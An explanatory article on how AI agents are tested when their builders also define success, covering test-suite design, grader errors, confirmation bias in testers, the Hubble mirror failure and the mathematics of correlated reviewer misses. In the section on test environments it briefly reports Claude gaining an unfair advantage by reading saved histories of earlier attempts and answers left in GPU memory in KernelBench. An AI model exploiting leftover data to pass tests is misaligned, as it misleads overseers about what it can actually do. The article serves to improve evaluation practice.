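# When the team that builds an AI agent also defines its success: blind spots and independent checks

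## What a team decides when it builds an agent and writes its tests

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as looking things up, calling other software and changing records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the term for an AI that can make plans, adapt over many steps with uncertain results, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer complaints and book travel.

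The builder of an AI agent, meaning the people or AI system that designed and made it, usually also tests it before it goes into service. The builder chooses which situations to test, defines success and decides what score is high enough. A blind spot is a situation or kind of failure that the builder does not think of or cannot detect. The builder may therefore neither design the agent to handle it nor test for it.

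A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, issues a refund through a payment tool, replies, and closes the support ticket. The shop's engineers write 40 tests. The agent passes a test if it issues the refund within the shop's $100 limit, replies politely, and closes the ticket. It passes 38 tests, or 95%. No test covers a gift recipient who returns something another person paid for, a customer who split the payment between a gift card and a credit card, or a refund that the bank rejects two days later.

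### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of the terms a newcomer needs. The last row of the table is an addition to the guide's list.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One test, with fixed inputs and success criteria (the written conditions under which the work counts as a pass) | A message about a broken $35 kettle, with an order record to match |
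| Attempt | One run of the agent at a task; Anthropic's word is "trial" | The agent deals with the kettle message once |
| Grader | The code, person or AI model that decides whether an attempt passed | Code looks up the refund and the ticket; a language model rates the politeness |
| Transcript | The full record of an attempt, including messages, tool calls and results | Everything the agent wrote, and every call to the payment tool |
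| Outcome | The actual state of the world or database after the attempt | Whether a $35 refund exists |
| Test suite | The collection of tasks on which the agent is scored | The 40 tasks |
| Release threshold | The lowest score at which the team will put the agent into service | 90% |

Newcomers most often confuse the transcript with the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The score from any test of an agent also reflects both the language model and the agent harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls.

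### Five decisions behind one score

The engineers first decide which situations to include. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, so 40 is a reasonable number. The retail part of τ-bench, a public test suite for customer-service agents, has 115 tasks covering cancellations, returns, exchanges, address changes and requests for information, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. Anthropic also warns that a suite which tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The shop's suite is unbalanced in the same way, because all 40 tasks require a refund. An agent that paid out on every request up to $100 could pass them too.

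Practitioners disagree about when to write the tasks. Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, generally advises against this, arguing that language models can fail in too many ways to predict. It recommends writing tests for errors teams have already found. The shop could have used both approaches. A written refund policy would have given the engineers some tasks on day one, and they would probably have found the gift recipients in old support tickets.

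The team also decides what counts as a pass. Much like the shop's test, Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires a processed refund of at most $100 and a resolved ticket. It also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, send a confirmation, finish within ten turns and base its reply on the refund policy it looked up. The shop's engineers left out these extra requirements, so a courteous reply can pass even if it gets the policy wrong. Anthropic suggests checking a task's wording by asking whether two experts in the subject, working separately, would reach the same verdict on the same attempt.

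Then the team has to choose a grader. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. An AI judge, a language model used as a grader, can handle free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run. Teams calibrate both against human graders, who are slow and expensive. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the records of 496 tasks from four public test suites and compare their own verdicts with the official ones. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%. The work took 89 hours, about 11 minutes a task.

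The error rate was lowest (9.8%) on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, where code compares database records and further checks cover what the agent told the customer. It was highest (30.5%) on LiveMCPBench, which relies on an AI judge. But the type of grader does not by itself determine the error rate. Of the two suites in between, the one that grades by code had an error rate of 20.0% and the one with an AI judge 13.5%. Vaghasiya and his co-authors offer a test suite of their own, so they have some interest in finding fault with the others, though the individual cases they describe are specific enough to check.

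Less obviously, the team also decides what the test environment contains. Engineers test a refund agent on a copy of the shop, not with real customers' money. The copy in τ-bench has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and gives the agent 15 tools, seven of which can change records. A second language model plays the customer. Anything the copy leaves out cannot go wrong in a test. If the simulated payment service accepts every refund, the agent will never face a rejected refund in testing, however carefully the tasks are worded.

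The copy can also contain leftover data that the agent shouldn't see. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. In KernelBench, another test suite, correct answers stayed in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent could fetch them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites this flaw as a reason to clear all old data between tasks.

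Last, the team decides what score is good enough, which depends on what the tests are for. To guard a working product, Anthropic's guide calls for a nearly 100% pass rate on regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do. Tests meant to find weaknesses should produce some failures, so the hamel.dev guide treats a 100% pass rate as a sign that the tests are too easy and suggests that 70% may be more informative. The shop uses one suite for both purposes.

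A success rate also makes an agent look more reliable than it is when customers expect the same service every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p* to the power *k*. At a 95% success rate, ten customers in a row all get correct service only about 60% of the time.

None of these choices has a settled standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The Singapore document does list what an evaluation report should record: the version of the system, the environment, the task specification, how the testers drew out the agent's abilities, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the agent's behaviour in the test to the risk in question. Someone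 given only a score, such as "95%", can ask for each of these.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguished verification from validation long before language models existed. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the written definition of what it should do. Validation checks that both the specification and the resulting system are what people need. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes verification as proof that the product complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it.

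The refund agent's 95% is a verification result. It measures how well the agent meets three conditions its engineers wrote, but not whether those conditions are sensible.

Even a mathematical proof, the strictest kind of verification, shows only that a program meets its specification. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) defines correctness using a condition φ on the starting state *s* and a condition ψ that relates *s* to the final state *t*. A program P is correct if, for every *s* and *t*, ψ(*s*, *t*) holds whenever φ(*s*) holds and P runs from *s* to completion in *t*. Proving this does not show that φ covers the cases people care about or that ψ describes what they want. A coding agent that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by narrowing φ to a simple case.

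In the shop example, φ is "the buyer is asking, paid with one card, and has a bank that accepts refunds", and ψ is "refund within the limit, polite reply, closed ticket". An agent could be proven to satisfy that specification and still mishandle every gift. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests whether language models can turn a programming problem into a correct formal specification, argues that writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck as agents get better at code and proofs.

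Verification and validation also call for different people. NASA notes that the developer who made the product often does the verification, with users and customers taking part. For validation, NASA wants the expected operators or users to do the work whenever possible. The same guidance describes systems that pass verification but then fail validation, which leads to delays, rework and sometimes cancellation. Its main remedy is to describe early on how people will use the system and to keep revising that description, because design problems cost less to fix when they are found sooner. Validation can begin before there is a product to try. NASA applies it to the requirements themselves, which should define the right behaviour in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A bank rejecting a refund is a common example of an abnormal condition.

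### Four kinds of gap

An agent can score high on tests that omit a situation, set the wrong pass condition, use a grader that cannot detect the failure, or set a threshold badly. Zhu and co-authors group such problems under two kinds of validity. A test has task validity if an agent can pass only by having the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a positive result means the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular test suites they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Both ideas apply to tasks that have already been written, though, and the shop's problems start before then.

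A team's tests can miss a situation that occurs in real use. Suppose a woman returns a scarf that her brother bought for her, and the agent refunds his card. She gets no money, and he learns that she didn't want the scarf. None of the team's 40 test tasks covers gift returns, so the agent's score stays at 95%. If one real request in ten were of an untested kind, and the agent failed all of those but still succeeded on 95% of the rest, its success rate in service would be 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. If the 40 tasks were a random sample of ordinary requests, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%, but it would apply only to ordinary requests. Testing another thousand of them would narrow the interval without testing any gift returns.

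A task can cover the right situation and still have the wrong pass condition. Suppose the engineers notice the split payments and add a task in which the customer paid $40 by credit card and $20 by gift card. The agent refunds the whole $60 to the gift card. The refund is within the limit, the reply is polite, and the ticket is closed, so the task passes, because its pass condition doesn't specify where the money should go.

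Published test suites contain the same error. Some airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In a τ²-Bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making either return. It passed because the success conditions did not require the returns. Tests can also fail agents that answer correctly. One agent correctly told a customer that the remaining flights cost $708, but it failed because the expected answer of $1,628 mistakenly included cancelled flights. τ-bench has been revised, but *J-tau*, a Japanese version published in October 2026, reports that the original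 still contains invalid tasks.

**Grader that cannot detect the failure.** The success condition may be sensible, such as "the customer has received the refund". But the shop's grader checks it by reading the shop's own database when the ticket closes, and the database lists the refund as processed. Two days later the bank sends the money back. The grader misses the failure because it runs too early and doesn't read the system that records it. An AI judge that reads only the agent's reply is even less able to detect the failure, because its only evidence of the refund is the agent's claim. hamel.dev advises reviewers to check whether an appointment has been made rather than whether the tool call succeeded. The equivalent for the shop is to check the payment provider's records some days later.

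**The threshold can be badly set.** The agent passed 38 of 40 tasks, or 95%, and the threshold was 90%, so the team released it. Suppose it paid out more than the limit in both failed tasks. The average counts those failures the same as two curt replies, but at 1,000 refunds a week, a 5% failure rate means about 50 overpayments. New tasks or a better grader wouldn't help, because the failures are already in the results. hamel.dev suggests reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for faults the team can tolerate. The shop could require 40 out of 40 on the amount and 36 on politeness, which would have blocked this agent's release.

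## How one mistaken assumption ends up in both the agent and its tests

A test can expose an agent's mistake only if the agent's behavior differs from what the test requires. People who write both rely on the same understanding of the job. If that understanding is wrong, even careful engineers acting in good faith can build an agent that does the wrong thing and write success criteria that require it, so the attempt passes.

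### A misreading copied into code and criteria

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds "within 30 days". The manager who wrote it meant 30 days from delivery. An engineer takes it to mean 30 days from the order and writes that into the agent's instructions. The same engineer writes a test in which a customer ordered a lamp 33 days ago, received it 26 days ago and wants to return it. Under the engineer's success criteria, the agent should politely refuse. It does, and passes. If delivery usually takes a week, the agent will turn away customers throughout the last week of the period the manager intended.

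Running the test again gives the same pass, and a colleague who compares the agent's instructions with the test finds nothing wrong because they match. To find the mistake, someone has to go back to the policy or ask the manager. If a second person wrote the test from the policy and read it correctly, the agent would fail, and the two people would have to find out who was right. If the second person misread it in the same way, the agent would still pass. How much a second person helps therefore depends on how often both people make the same mistakes.

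Engineers may not realise that they are guessing. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm (*Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*) surveyed 60 people whose work involves software testing. A common problem in the answers was that testers assumed they knew what the customer needed without getting enough feedback from users.

Programming courses provide some evidence on misreadings, because many students each write both a program and its tests from the same assignment. Researchers can then run each student's tests against everyone else's programs. In one such experiment, tests by students whose own program was correct exposed 87% of the flawed programs, compared with 63% for tests by students whose program was wrong. That gap would be expected if students carried their misunderstandings into their tests, but it could also arise because weaker programmers write weaker tests for other reasons. In other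 research, students did not report trouble understanding the specification, yet they often wrote tests that didn't match it.

### Testing what should work

All 40 of the shop's tasks describe a refund that the agent should pay. Programmers call this happy-path testing, which means checking the ordinary case in which everything goes as planned. Psychologists would see it as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", proposed only sets that fitted the guess, and announced a wrong rule.

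*The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, a doctoral thesis (Salman, 2019), reports an experiment on whether testers behave in the same way. Salman ran it with two colleagues, Turhan and Vegas, at the University of Oulu in Finland. The results cover 42 first-year master's students, who designed tests on paper, without running them, for MusicFone, an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. The students worked from the written requirements and a screenshot of the app. Half had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time left, and the other half had an hour.

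The researchers called a test consistent if it checks something the requirements state, and inconsistent if it checks something they leave open. If the requirements say only that a phone number field accepts digits and rejects letters, typing letters into it is a consistent test, and typing a plus sign for an international call is an inconsistent one. In the shop, a test that the agent refuses a $120 refund is consistent because the engineers wrote down the $100 limit. A test of a gift return is inconsistent if nobody wrote anything about gifts.

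The students produced 371 valid tests, 174 in the half-hour group and 197 in the hour group. The researchers counted 18 possible consistent tests and 50 possible inconsistent ones, and scored each student by

*z* = *c*/18 − *i*/50,

where *c* and *i* are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student wrote. A student with seven consistent tests and two inconsistent ones would score 0.39 − 0.04 = 0.35. A score of zero means equal coverage of both kinds. All 42 students scored above zero, although their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think up inconsistent tests.

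The group given an hour wrote 21 more consistent tests than the group given half an hour, but only two more inconsistent ones, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers also missed some inconsistent tests. Before the experiment, they tried to list every possible test and included 37 inconsistent ones. The students thought of 13 more inconsistent tests but no new consistent ones.

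None of these students had written MusicFone or had to release it, yet they still mostly checked what the requirements specified. Authorship alone therefore doesn't explain the habit, and a separate tester who works from the builder's specification can share it.

The experiment has clear limits. More than 80% of the participants had less than six months' testing experience, the app was unfamiliar, and students who could not run their tests never had the satisfaction of finding a bug. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment three times, twice at outside sites, and pooled the results of all four experiments. The preference for consistent tests was again significant and, unlike in the first experiment, time pressure significantly increased it. The results also differed between sites, for reasons the researchers could not identify.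 The preference is therefore better established than the effect of time pressure on it.

It is less clear whether experience helps. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 professional testers for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* and concluded that experience makes testers more inclined to try to break the software. Some earlier experiments support this, but in others, years of development or testing made no difference to confirmation bias. In one of those, which measured the bias with puzzles based on Wason's, researchers showed significantly less of it than people with other job titles, including testers.

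*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, links confirmation bias in testing to more defects reaching users. In an industry experiment, negative tests, which try something the requirements implicitly forbid or do not cover, were more likely to find defects than positive tests. Yet 35 of the 60 practitioners in Enoiu's survey said negative tests made up 25% or less of their own suites, and 12 of those 35 said less than 5%.

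Testing only what the specification describes does little harm when the specification is complete. If the shop's written requirements included instructions for gifts, split payments and rejected refunds, a tester who only followed the list would cover all three. But few specifications are that thorough, and people who leave a situation out of the specification tend to leave it out of their tests too.

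### When the suite becomes the specification

Builders usually run an agent's test suite, read the failures, change the agent's instructions and run the suite again, keeping the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds the agent fits the suite closely, but behaviour that no task measures can get better or worse without anyone noticing.

Suppose an early version of the refund agent asks every customer, "Did you pay for this order yourself?" The question happens to protect people who return gifts. But in two test tasks the simulated customer ignores it, so the agent leaves the ticket open and fails. The engineers delete the question, and the score rises from 36 out of 40 to 38. The agent has improved by the only measure they have, but it has lost the one step that would have stopped it from refunding the brother for his sister's scarf.

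A held-out set of tasks, which the engineers could not see while tuning, would show whether the agent had merely adapted to those 40 tasks. But if the same engineers had written the held-out tasks earlier, with the same idea of what customers ask for, none of those tasks would involve gifts either.

Pan, in *The Eval Suite That Became the Spec Nobody Agreed To*, argues that for most teams the test suite is the only precise statement of what the agent should do. In conventional software, Pan writes, product managers write the requirements and engineers write the tests, so a disagreement between them is visible. With agents, the written requirement is often something like "be helpful and accurate", and one engineer decides what that means by writing the expected answers. In a task about a refund, the engineer may be deciding whether the agent should quote the policy or pass the customer to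 a human, and whether it should offer to start the return. The product manager and the lawyers may never see those decisions.

Pan also describes how a test suite can leave out hard cases. An engineer testing a scheduling agent writes eleven tasks, none with conflicting time zones, because the right answer is awkward to define. The product page still promises that the agent handles scheduling from start to finish. The suite can also go out of date. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the tests, an agent that follows the new policy will start to fail, and an engineer in a hurry might change it back to the old policy. Pan's post is a practitioner's opinion and offers no data on how often any of this happens, but a particular team can easily check for it. If the change history of the test files lists only engineers, they have been writing the product's requirements.

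### Deadlines and pride

A deadline affects which faults testers look for. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a research review, describes an experiment in which people testing software by hand under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour. That would be consistent with testers looking for the easiest defects first. The professional testers Salman's team interviewed also named time pressure as a major reason for checking that software works instead of trying to break it.

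Deadlines also affect what counts as a pass, and even an honest team can mislead itself. Suppose the refund agent handles 35 of the 40 tasks correctly (87.5%), and the threshold for release is 90%. The grader fails two good attempts and passes two bad ones, so the score is still 35. The evening before the release, the engineers review the five failures and correctly change two of them to passes, which raises the score to 37 out of 40 (92.5%). But nobody reviews the passes, where the grader's other two mistakes are, so the agent goes into service with a score five percentage points too high.

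Checking only the unwelcome results introduces bias. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that graders do make mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of passes along with the failures would reduce this bias. People can also change their minds about what they want as they read an agent's output, which makes it easier to excuse a borderline attempt.

Pride probably adds to this, although the evidence is weaker. People tend to overvalue things they helped to make, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. A builder who has spent a month on an agent may see a curt reply as efficient when a stranger would call it rude. Enoiu and colleagues found that practitioners recognised ownership bias, but they investigated it by asking whether people adapt existing tests or write new ones, which is weak evidence of how leniently people judge their own work.

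In the same survey, 87% of participants called preconceptions a cause for concern in testing, and 70% accepted that preconceptions affected their own judgments. They found it easier to see bias in other people. Working in a group does not reliably correct the bias. When 12 participants tried to work out a hidden rule for scoring dice, collaboration often led to groupthink.

### Testing one's own work and testing other people's

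The obvious experiment would have the same people test their own software and someone else's, with known faults in each. Few studies make this comparison directly, and there is even less evidence about AI agents. In most research on confirmatory testing, participants test software that someone else wrote.

The closest evidence comes from a course in which students wrote tests for their own programs. Part of their grade depended on branch coverage, the share of the possible paths at a program's decision points that the tests run. Their tests averaged 95.4% coverage, but when researchers ran them against the whole class's programs, the average student's tests caught only 13.6% of the bugs. Most students had tested only the mainstream behaviour.

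The result shows that tests can exercise nearly all of their author's program and still miss most of the mistakes that other people make with the same assignment. The drop from one percentage to the other doesn't measure how much testing suffers when people test their own work, because the two percentages measure different things. About 90% of the test suites closely resembled one another, so swapping tests with a classmate would often have added little.

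A more direct comparison comes from violence risk assessment, where psychiatrists and courts use standard questionnaires and scoring schemes to estimate whether a person will commit violence. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) combined studies of how accurately these tools predict violence, and compared studies that a tool's designers helped write with independent studies. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, which discusses one of these tools, reports that predictive validity, a measure of this accuracy, was about twice as high when the designers did the evaluation.

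This need not mean the designers were dishonest, since they may use their tool more skilfully than others do, or study the kind of offender it was designed for. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* notes that designers often take part in early research because of their specialised expertise, but also that some may earn royalties from the tool. The size of the gap matters more to a buyer than the explanation, because the buyer will not have the designers on hand. A shop that buys a refund agent is in a similar position, though the factor of two comes from forensic psychology and can't be assumed to apply to software.

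### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 and could not focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) attributes the problem to a main mirror polished to the wrong shape. The error was ten times larger than the specification allowed.

The curve of Hubble's mirror is hard to measure directly. Opticians therefore use a null corrector, an instrument that makes a correctly shaped mirror look like part of a sphere, which is easy to check. They measure the mirror, polish away the deviations and measure again. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, built a new null corrector from two small mirrors and a lens. The lens had to be within a hundredth of a millimetre of its proper position, but it was about 1.3 millimetres off.

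The investigators' best explanation is that a technician measured from the wrong surface. A beam of light should have bounced off the end of a measuring rod, but it probably bounced off a cap on the rod where the dark coating had chipped. The mount couldn't move the lens far enough to match this measurement, so someone added spacers, which put the lens in the wrong place. Each round of polishing then brought the mirror closer to the wrong shape.

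Perkin-Elmer relied on the same instrument to verify the finished mirror. The mirror matched the instrument's template more closely than the contract required. Like the shop's tests, the final check depended on the same assumption as the work it was checking.

Unlike the shop's engineers, Perkin-Elmer's had evidence to the contrary. A second null corrector, made entirely of lenses, showed the error, and so did a device that imitated a perfect mirror, which the engineers used to align the equipment. The division that made the mirror considered both less accurate than the new instrument and blamed the discrepancies on faults in the two devices. The lens-only instrument was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength of light and the imitation mirror to 0.14, while the actual mirror was off by about 0.4. Neither device could have certified the mirror to its final precision, but both could easily have detected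 an error that large.

The same confusion between measuring precisely and detecting large errors affected the final tests. Nobody fully tested the assembled telescope, because doing so would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself. The investigators point out that a much less demanding test could have caught the error. NASA could also have cross-checked the mirror using Eastman Kodak's backup mirror or the different instruments Kodak had used to make it.

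The project was short of time, its costs had risen several-fold, and it was under threat of cancellation. Managers did not act on an urgent recommendation for independent tests. Some people in the division worried about the conflicting readings, but the investigators found no sign that they formally raised their concerns outside it. After the polishing, the company abandoned a final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money. A second measurement had been available for much of the project, but the division did not have to give anyone outside it a satisfactory explanation of why it disagreed with the first.

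### What the builder finds fastest

Builders are well placed to test their own work because they know how the parts fit together, which ones are fragile and what changed recently. They can find and fix a fault within minutes, while an outsider may need days to learn the system. ASTQB's *Fundamentals of Testing*, training material from a US certification body for software testers, expects candidates to know the drawbacks of independent testing as well as its benefits.

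The Hubble case also supports this argument. The quality assurance staff at NASA and Perkin-Elmer were not optics experts and could not have recognised the conflicting readings as a warning. The investigators thought the designer of the null correctors would probably have taken the readings seriously, had that person followed how the instruments were used. The designer knew the instruments well but did not belong to the division that had come to rely on one of them. An independent reviewer without that knowledge might also have approved the mirror.

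Builders are best at finding faults in which the agent does something they did not intend. Suppose the payment tool takes amounts in cents but the agent enters dollars, so a customer who is owed $35 receives 35 cents. The engineer who connected the tool will recognise the mistake at once. The same engineer may know that the tool retries after a lost connection, and will think to test whether a customer can receive two refunds. An outsider who had read only the refund policy would have no reason to test that. Builders are also well placed to notice when a recent change to the instructions has stopped the agent from closing tickets.

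That knowledge helps much less when the agent does exactly what the builder intended but the intention was wrong. The misread 30-day period and the refund that goes to the brother who bought the scarf are both faults of this kind. The manager who wrote the policy could spot the first by reading one refusal. A support worker who handles gift returns every January could point out the second before the engineers had written any code.

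## Calculating how much a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can help only with what the first one missed. If two people each miss 7% of situations and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 0.5% of situations (7% of 7%). If they miss exactly the same situations, 7% will still be missed and the second review adds nothing.

Software engineers worked out the arithmetic in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority's answer counts. The method depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input. The same reasoning applies to reviewers if "a program fails on an input" is replaced with "a reviewer overlooks a situation". *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) similarly applied the mathematics to ways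 of finding faults in a single program, and showed that repeated uses of one method are not independent of each other.

### Two reviewers from the same pool

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treated the programmers who write a program as a random draw from a population who could have written it. They defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on input *x*. Applied to reviewers, θ(*x*) is the probability that someone picked at random from a pool, such as the shop's engineers, overlooks situation *x*.

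A typical reviewer's overall miss rate is E[θ], the average of θ(*x*) over all situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Suppose two reviewers from the pool work without talking to each other. In any one situation their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)². Averaging over all situations gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between situations, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². It follows that

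E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is what the result would be if the reviewers' misses were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally easy to miss. So whenever some situations are easier to miss than others, even two reviewers who have never met will miss the same ones more often than independence would predict.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both tosses happen under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

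The effect can be much larger in a review. Suppose 90% of the situations the refund agent meets are ordinary, and an engineer overlooks each of these with probability 0.02. The other 10% are awkward, such as gift returns and split payments, and an engineer overlooks each of these with probability 0.5. With these invented numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

- One engineer misses: E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.018 + 0.05 = 0.068, or 6.8%.
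- Two engineers both miss: E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.00036 + 0.025 = 0.02536, or about 2.5%.
- Independence would predict: E[θ]² = 0.068² = 0.004624, or about 0.5%.
- The difference is the variance: 0.02536 − 0.004624 = 0.020736.

Dividing 0.02536 by 0.068 gives 0.373, so the second engineer also misses about 37% of what the first misses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write the same quantity as E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], which here is 0.068 + 0.305.

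The second engineer is as careful as the first and also misses 6.8% of all situations, but misses a larger share of the ones the first engineer missed, because most of those are awkward. Out of 1,000 situations, the first engineer misses 68, of which 50 are awkward and 18 are ordinary. The second misses 25 of the 50 and almost none of the 18. If every situation were equally hard, with a miss probability of 0.068, the second engineer would miss only about five of the 68.

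Adding more engineers closes the gaps slowly. A third engineer leaves about 12.5 of the 1,000 situations uncovered and a fourth about 6.3, because each one still misses half of the awkward situations that remain. If their misses were independent, three engineers would leave 0.3 uncovered.

Eckhardt and Lee found a similar shortfall for programs that vote. They assumed a plausible spread of difficulty in which an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Five voting programs then fail about a hundred times less often than one, whereas they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Voting can even do harm, because if 60% of the population of programs would get an input wrong, a larger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority. This problem doesn't arise in the calculations for the shop, where one reviewer's objection is enough to raise an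 issue. It can arise in a panel of AI judges that decides by majority, and such a panel may also have far fewer effective votes than members.

### A reviewer who finds different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The probability that both programs fail on the same input becomes

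E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose a support worker does the second review instead of another engineer. The support worker has handled hundreds of gift returns but pays less attention to routine refunds, so they overlook ordinary situations with probability 0.06 and awkward ones with probability 0.1.

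- The support worker alone misses: 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.054 + 0.01 = 0.064, or 6.4%.
- The engineer and the support worker both miss: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00108 + 0.005 = 0.00608, or about 0.6%.
- The share of the engineer's misses that the support worker also misses: 0.00608 / 0.068 = 0.089, or about 9%.

| Out of 1,000 situations | Ordinary (900) | Awkward (100) | Total |
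|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer misses | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| A second engineer also misses | 0.4 | 25 | 25.4 |
| A support worker also misses | 1.1 | 5 | 6.1 |

On their own, the support worker and the second engineer have almost the same miss rate, 6.4% and 6.8% respectively. But adding the support worker to the first engineer reduces misses slightly more than adding three engineers does.

The second reviewer does not have to be good overall. Someone who missed every ordinary situation and a tenth of the awkward ones would have a miss rate of 91%. Together, this reviewer and the engineer would miss 18 + 5 = 23 situations, fewer than two engineers would. The engineer already covers most of the ordinary situations, so the second reviewer adds most by checking the awkward ones.

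A reviewer who works differently must also be reliable enough. One who missed 30% of ordinary situations and 45% of awkward ones would leave about 28 situations uncovered, more than a second engineer would. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that, for programs, a very different method can still be the worse choice if it is much less reliable.

In the example the covariance is small but positive (0.001728), so the support worker does slightly worse on the engineer's misses than on situations in general. Littlewood and Miller showed that a pair can in theory do better than it would if the two people's misses were independent. If the support worker missed 7% of ordinary situations and only 1% of awkward ones, they would still miss 6.4% overall, but only 2.6% of what the engineer missed. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in advance for a real system.

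### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Both models show what follows if difficulty varies, but only an experiment can measure how much it varies. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program in Pascal and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

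Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 results per test with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests.

From the individual failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, the researchers calculated how often two or more programs would fail on the same test if failures were independent. The probability that none fails is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). Subtracting this and the probability of exactly one failure from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the data, gives the expected number as 127 in a million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction,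 when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student considered only one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. Working at different universities or having more experience did little to prevent shared faults. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others shared.

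Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found programs that failed on the same inputs because of apparently different errors. This fits the idea that some situations are difficult in themselves. Two reviewers might likewise miss the same gift return for different reasons, one because they never thought of gifts and the other because they were sure the payment tool would handle them.

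### The dispute over the experiment

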